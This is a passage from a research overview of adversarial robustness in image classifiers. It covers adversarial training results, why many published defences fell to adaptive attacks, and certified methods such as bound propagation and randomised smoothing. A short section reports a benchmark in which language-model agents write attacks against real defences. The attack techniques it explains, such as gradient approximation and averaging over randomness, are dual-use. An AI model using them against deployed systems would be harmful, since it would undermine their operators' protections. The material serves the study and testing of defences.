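| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
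| 2020 | Larger network with extra data | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Images from a better diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data, more computation | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Large vision transformer, longer training | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2024 entry, a WideResNet with 366 million weights, is the top CIFAR-10 model on *RobustBench*, at 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million images, using one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven drawn from a pool of 300 million distinct generated ones. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The 2025 entry, a transformer by Wu and colleagues, reached 74.97% but is missing from the ranking's stored tables. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the ranking's newest model dated from 2024, so the ranking no longer includes the latest work.

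Small differences between the most robust models mean little. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* is meant to list the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and it lists MeanSparse at 73.10%, probably because another attack lowered the model's accuracy further. The transformer's figure comes from AutoAttack alone and could also fall under another attack.

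On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the best listed model is a large transformer called Swin-L, with a robust accuracy of 59.68% and a clean accuracy of 78.62%. In 2019, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 29.22%. The attack used in training can take fairly little compute even at this scale. Reznik and colleagues describe a Swin-L from the same ranking whose developers used only three PGD steps per image in each of 300 passes through the data.

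### A predicted ceiling

To find out how far more computation could take this, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out more than 200 training runs on CIFAR-10 with networks and datasets of different sizes. They fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The constants B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Halving both therefore multiplies the computation by more than 350.

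E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. For perfect generated images it is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results,

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

which puts the ceiling at about 90%. For one of the best real generators, E is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. They estimate that getting close to the 90% would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The record model's training would take one such chip less than six weeks at full speed.

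The formula also suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network less than a third as large as the previous record-holder, using the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network.

They then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than on the clean versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the human participants made the same mistake as the network.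 With the invalid images removed, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The match between the two 90% figures could be a coincidence. Nobody attacked the participants directly, so 90.46% isn't a measure of human robust accuracy. The figure also depends on which network was used to produce the images, and attacks on a less robust network would probably have confused people less. But the invalid images show that a model could score 100% on this benchmark only by labeling some images incorrectly.

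Later progress has been slow, as predicted, but the results don't test the predicted ceiling. The best AutoAttack score rose by only about 1.3 points from the WideResNet to the transformer. The transformer has a similar number of weights and seems to have trained on about as many images in total, but with only 50 million distinct generated images. This suggests that a better architecture can improve on the curve, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted only to WideResNets. Their ceiling also extrapolates to nearly a billion times the computation of their largest run, so it is more useful as a warning against relying on computation alone than as a limit on what is possible.

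### Does accuracy on ordinary images have to fall?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that robust classifiers must lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs in their artificial dataset, where the most accurate classifier relies on many weak features that an attacker can reverse. If photographs contain similar features, a network that stops using them loses useful information.

In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued the opposite, based on measured distances between real images. In CIFAR-10, any two images from different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual limit on perturbations. Perturbations within that limit can't make images from different classes coincide, so some function labels every one of these images correctly and gives the same label after any allowed perturbation. They attribute the trade-off to training methods that fail to find such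 a function.

Both arguments can be right. Yang and colleagues show that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but they don't show that anyone can learn one from 50,000 examples that also works on new images. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would be robust on the training set, yet it does poorly on new photographs. Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests that learning a classifier that is both robust and accurate on new images could take a great deal of data.

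Bunzel measured the loss of accuracy across 186 robust models. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a robust model's clean accuracy and that of each of two ordinary models, one with the same or a similar architecture and one with the highest accuracy on record.

| Dataset and budget | Gap to a similar ordinary model | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
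| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The first column better measures how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs and sometimes from enormous private datasets. But about half of the comparisons in that column use a related architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the others hardly change.

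The pattern suggests that a shortage of data explains much of the lost accuracy on clean images. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class, and the loss is about twice as large. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together since 2019. The transformer of Wu and colleagues reaches 95.8% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues started from. It is still 3.7 points behind the best ordinary models, and nobody knows whether enough data would close that gap.

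### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after perturbations exceeded the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 used in training. Changing the norm can matter just as much, because a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks isn't trained on the large changes to single pixels that an ℓ2 budget allows. The same MNIST network seemed to resist large ℓ2 perturbations too, but later attacks that didn't rely on its gradients succeeded with much smaller ones.

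*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, runs models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ list against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and reports failures that testing with one norm misses. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels.) Developers can train against several norms at once, but this seems to reduce clean accuracy more than training against one. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) share an architecture. The one trained against ℓ1 attacks labels 87.1% of clean images correctly, and the one trained against all three norms labels 81.7% correctly. Different teams trained them, so the difference may have other causes as well.

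Adversarial training also affects how networks handle changes that no attacker chose. It makes them worse at recognising pictures in fog, but helps on average over many kinds of noise, blur and weather. In *RobustBench*'s test on CIFAR-10 images with a range of such changes, one network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 82.8% and a version trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 88.2%, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network. Both adversarially trained networks had extra training data, though, and methods designed for these changes reached 92.8%.

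Average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. In 2020 Han Xu and colleagues examined an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The network correctly labelled 93% of clean automobiles and 67% of attacked ones, but only 65% of clean cats and 17% of attacked ones. Ordinary training produced no comparable gap on clean images. Cats look much like dogs and other animals in such small pictures, so telling them apart probably depends more on the fine detail that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore.

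## Why have so many other defences failed?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and usually lowers clean accuracy, so researchers have proposed hundreds of other defences. Few have survived careful re-testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

Most of these failures happen because the designers attack their own defence and, when the attack fails, conclude that the network is robust. But an attack can also fail because it doesn't suit the defence, and then the network may have as many adversarial examples as before.

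### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. They first trained a network with its scores divided by a constant, called the temperature, before softmax, which made its probabilities less extreme. They then trained a second network to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and removed the division after training. They expected the softer training targets to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. On one dataset, the defence cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to 0.5%.

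The attack failed because of the rounding problem that can stall PGD. Removing the division by a temperature of 100 made the scores about a hundred times larger, which left the attacker no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by 100 again restores the gradient without changing any label, because the highest score stays the highest. Carlini and Wagner's margin attack, which uses the scores directly, fooled distilled networks every time.

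Researchers call this gradient masking: the defence hides or scrambles the gradient, but the adversarial examples are still there.

### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors, first against an attacker who didn't know the detector existed, and then against an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence.

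Six of the detectors did much worse than their designers reported, even against the first attacker, often because the original tests used weak attacks such as FGSM. One detector, which checked the network's inner layers for signs of an attack, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of clean images. At those rates, if one image in a thousand were adversarial, only about one alarm in 350 would be correct.

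Some detectors relied on peculiarities of a dataset. One used the fact that adversarial digits vary in directions in which ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around MNIST digits, which attacks tend to lighten slightly. An attacker can leave the border alone, and CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border. Another detector was based on the assumption that adversarial examples produce unusual activations in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of them produced more typical activations than the original pictures did.

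The best detector ran the image through the network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejected it if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They realised that gradient descent handled their objective badly, so they looked instead for perturbations that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once. These evaded the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have seemed sound, with an adaptive test to support it. It did make attacks harder, since perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

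A later detector failed because it relied on traces that existing attacks leave but new ones can avoid. It added noise to each image and checked how much the scores shifted. This test could detect examples from PGD, which tend to have unusually high confidence, and examples from attacks that minimise the perturbation, which lie so close to a boundary that noise changes their label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, avoided both traces by adjusting the attacked image until its scores matched those of a clean image from another class. When they also accounted for the noise, the detection rate fell from the reported 71.4% to zero, lower than the false-alarm rate on clean images.

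### Hidden gradients in seven of nine defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. None had a mathematical guarantee of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

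Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, both 0.660 and 0.661 become 0.7, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Over larger changes, the output rises by about as much as the input. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked such defences by keeping the rounding when they computed the network's answer, but computing the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds an adversarial example.

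Other defences use randomness. One resized each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a blank frame, so a perturbation that worked for one arrangement might fail for the next. Its designers had tested attacks on a small set of fixed arrangements and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random arrangements, the same method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

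PixelDefend used a generative model to redraw each image as a more probable one before classifying it. The redrawing took so many steps that PixelDefend's designers thought nobody could usefully compute a gradient through them. But the redrawn image looks much like the original, so the approximation that works for rounding works here too.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy on re-testing |
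|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combining it with adversarial training produced a less robust network than adversarial training alone, probably because the designers used a weak attack in training, so the network did not learn to resist stronger ones.

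The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
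- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each should be impossible if the attack works properly. A white-box attacker, for example, can always ignore the weights and use a black-box attack, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. But in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%, so the 80% overstated the defence's robustness.

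One defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, half the pixel range. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier can beat the 10% accuracy of guessing. The designers nevertheless presented their graph of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues found that the defence computed its outputs in a numerically unstable way. When they removed the unstable steps and strengthened the attack, accuracy with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) fell from a reported 57% to below 5%.

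Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, and report that the checks miss some cases among defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

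### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences with some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, covering a range of strategies, and showed that all of them were less robust than claimed. The table gives six results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Budget (ℓ∞) | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on re-testing |
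|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Most of the original adaptive attacks failed for ordinary reasons. Ensemble diversity, for example, trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels. Its design doesn't hide the gradient, but the original evaluation stopped the attack too early, after ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and adding a different kind of attack cut it to zero.

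k-Winners Take All hides the gradient on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off and make the loss jump. The gradient at one point says nothing about what lies beyond the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image. The defence had actually made adversarial training far less effective.

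Mixup inference blends the image with randomly chosen pictures and averages the network's answers. Its designers had run separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, but averaging failed attacks usually produces another failed attack. Averaging the gradient at every step worked much better, reducing accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the designers had reported for the same network without blending.

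The hardest case was asymmetrical adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to survive. It trains one detector per class and gives the label whose detector responds most strongly. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But the correct class's score can rise just as much, which leaves the label unchanged, so even a perfect optimiser could have maximised the objective without fooling the network. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others.

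Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so their results don't show that every defence fails. Some of the defences kept part of their robustness. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, and its underlying network seemed to have learned slightly more robust features even without adversarial training. But the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate.

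### What a standard test can catch

Many of these mistakes involve badly chosen settings, which a fixed test can avoid. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which leaves the user no settings to choose. It combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on the usual loss.
2. Auto-PGD on a ratio of gaps between scores, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
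3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces each of nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The ratio in the second attack deals with the problem behind defensive distillation, because multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. Square Attack covers cases where the gradient is useless. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four matters because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. For example, if two attacks each succeed on 50% of the test images, and 25% of the test images are common to both, together they succeed on 75%.

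AutoAttack is good at exposing careless evaluations, but it doesn't suit every defence. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded where their own attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors, which may reject an image instead of labelling it.

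### Newer versions of old ideas

Diffusion models have revived the idea behind PixelDefend. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed adding enough random noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, then removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification. They reported a robust accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But the method combines randomness with a long chain of computation, and both had misled earlier evaluations. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim used attacks better suited to the method and measured about 50%. This is still far above PixelDefend's 9%, so diffusion purification seems to offer some protection.

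In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that processes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. Attacks on it produced changes that looked like parts of the target object, as they do for adversarially trained networks, which seemed to be independent evidence of robustness. Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues traced the defence's apparent strength to gradient masking, caused by its randomness and the way it combined predictions. Adaptive attacks cut robust accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both, so recognisable perturbations evidently don't guarantee that a network is robust.

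### Can AI agents break defences?

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason weak evaluations get published. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples within a fixed budget. It succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unmodified images. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a course on testing robustness.

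| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These results come from the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the figures are probably a poor guide to what current agents can do.

In the earlier version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22 of them. A one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the software, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. The agent never correctly identified a fix for gradients that existed but pointed in useless directions, which is the part of the job most like the work of Athalye and colleagues.

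No agent could score 100% if some of the defences are truly robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept just over half of its clean accuracy under PGD, so that attack wouldn't count as a break. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack doesn't definitively refute the original paper, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. They had in mind tools like AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks on every defence. An agent that reads each defence's code and writes a new attack for it is closer to a human expert, and could let designers find such mistakes before they publish.

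### Does this research make real systems safer?

Some researchers doubt that another decade of such work would be worthwhile. In 2025 Javier Rando and colleagues, several of whom had broken many of these defences, argued that the field had made little progress even on small perturbations of images, where success is easy to define and measure. They warned that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and evaluate, so research on them could make even less progress.

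Edward Raff and colleagues object from the point of view of an organisation that uses machine learning. They found limited evidence of real attacks and argue that the risk often doesn't justify robust training, especially when ordinary security measures would work better. For example, a company can restrict who submits images or have a person check important decisions. Stickers that fooled research models mostly failed on commercial cars, which gives this argument some support.

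The defences also seem to have had little practical use. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen they broke. They justified the work as a way to help researchers design and test better defences. Carlini and colleagues add that fooling an image classifier is a relatively simple security task, so an AI agent that can't do it probably can't exploit more complicated AI systems.

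Raff and colleagues' argument is strongest when an operator controls the inputs or can catch errors later. It is weaker for a service that accepts pictures from anyone and acts on them automatically, and they accept that some uses need robust models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes, however, that no existing defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed models that process both images and text. Adversarial training, the main defence to have survived a decade of re-testing, becomes harder to use as models grow and protects poorly against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

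## Can a network be proved safe from small perturbations?

Adversarially trained networks have withstood years of attacks, but a stronger attack could still lower their measured accuracy. A proof rules out a successful attack on a given image by showing that no perturbation within the budget changes its label. The distance within which the proof holds is the image's certified radius. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as the budget.

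Certified accuracy may underestimate a model's true robust accuracy, because a proof can fail even when the image is safe. Accuracy under attack may overestimate it, so the true value lies between the two.

A proof also doesn't show that the label is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can have a large certified radius for that mistake.

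### Bounding every layer

One method checks all the permitted images at once. Each pixel value starts as a range, from ε below its original value to ε above. Simple arithmetic then gives a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the true label still has the highest score in the worst case these ranges allow, no permitted perturbation can change the network's label.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, that answers "frog" when this score is positive:

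s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

With ε = 0.1, the first term lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which proves that the answer stays "frog". With ε = 0.2, the ranges are 0.5 to 1.3 and 0 to 0.7, so the lower bound is −0.2 and the proof fails, even though no permitted input changes the answer. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest first term, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest second term, which needs x₁ = 0.8, and no single input has both values.

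Better tools describe each neuron with a linear formula in the inputs, which avoids some of these impossible combinations. An exact method also splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller, the second term is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. The score is positive in both cases, so the proof now succeeds.

Each ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Practical tools compute bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound.

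Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that this combination, run on graphics processors, still performs best. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample. The runner-up's developers built their tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. But many of the networks tested were tiny. The two CIFAR-10 transformers had about 70,000 weights each and labelled only about 60% of clean images correctly. One benchmark used VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change.

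Certified training makes proofs easier by training a network on its own worst-case bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for CIFAR-10 with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and a clean accuracy of 83.54%. For a budget of 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.49% and clean accuracy was 57.19%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports similar certified accuracies of 65.08% and 35.84% for the same two budgets. Differences this small mean little, because *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that earlier researchers had inflated their results by tuning on the test set.

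The low figure at 8/255 comes from training a network that a tool could verify, not from loose proofs. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the test images undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. For a wider network at 2/255, 14.33% of the images remained undecided.

### Networks that change slowly

A second way to get a guarantee is to limit how fast the scores can change. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, an ℓ2 perturbation of length r moves the list of scores by a distance of at most Lr. That movement closes the gap between the top two scores fastest by lowering one and raising the other equally, which reduces the gap by √2·Lr. The label therefore can't change within a radius of

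(top score − second score) / (√2·L)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. A large lead guarantees only a small radius if L is also large. Brau and colleagues describe an ordinary ResNet-56 that had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture but lost it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, but it is often very loose. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful even if the real constant is much smaller.

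Designers therefore build each layer so that it can't increase distances. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, have this property, and so does ReLU. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and a single run gives both the label and its certified radius. Training still has to produce large leads, or the radii will be close to zero. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, so this method doesn't work for ordinary transformers.

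*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach up to two billion weights. Its network keeps its matrices orthogonal throughout training and mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of the values sideways. On CIFAR-10, it reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Certified accuracy fell to 68.6% at twice that radius and 55.8% at three times. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 57.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 was 41.2%.

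Lipschitz methods also work for ℓ∞ budgets, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the state of the art on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy reported at that budget appears to be 41.78%, from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which added generated images to the training data.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

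Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. It adds random noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of σ, and asks the network to label the noisy copy. After many repetitions, the most frequent label is the answer of a new "smoothed" classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this answer can be trusted. If the top label has a probability of p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

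R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a top label that wins at least 90% of the votes, it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the top label keeps some of its votes. The worst possible network would give the top label exactly 90% of the old cloud and place the other 10% where the move does most damage. Those are the points farthest along the direction of δ, because moving the cloud increases their probability by the largest factor. The worst network's boundary is therefore a flat surface at right angles to δ, 1.28 standard deviations from the image. After the move,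 the top label's share of the votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A perturbation of length 0.3 moves the cloud 0.6 standard deviations and leaves the top label with at least 75% of the votes. For the worst network, a perturbation of length 0.64 moves the cloud's centre to the surface and ties the vote. Real networks are rarely this bad, but the guarantee covers all of them. No one can prove a larger radius from the votes alone, because the worst network has the same votes and changes its answer just beyond R.

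More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each image. A second smoothed model chooses the level and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

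### A statistical guarantee, and its price

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess which class the network predicts most often, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit for p_A. This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large.

Using fewer copies gives a smaller certified radius. If 90% of the copies get the top label and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, that result establishes only that p_A is above about 0.9999, which limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

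Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker could exploit this by pushing votes towards a tie.

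Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided special training by using an existing diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. They ran one denoising step instead of the usual hundreds, which was both faster and more accurate, probably because each extra step adds new noise and destroys information about the original image. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best.

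*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this classifier beat an earlier leading method by 5.6 points at a radius of 0.25 and 6.1 points at 0.5. But certifying each image took between 10⁸ and 10⁹ runs of the network.

### The ℓ∞ barrier

Smoothing works much less well against ℓ∞ perturbations, because tiny changes to many values add up to a large ℓ2 perturbation. In an image with n values, an ℓ2 radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√n. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of about 2.3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and a third of a level on ImageNet.

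A different kind of noise can't fix this. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that any noise that protects every possible network against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε must have a standard deviation of order ε√n in almost all of an image's n pixel values. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that is 1.74, ignoring constant factors, which is larger than the whole range from black to white. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also found that the way ordinary Gaussian noise scales with dimension is close to the best possible.

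The barrier applies to certificates that work for any network and use only the votes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests that collecting more information about the network could overcome it. Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods use such information.

### How much can researchers prove?

The table compares leading certified results with the clean accuracy of the undefended classifiers that Carlini and colleagues used. The last column gives leading results for adversarially trained networks under attack, excluding the diffusion classifier, which takes too much computation to be practical.

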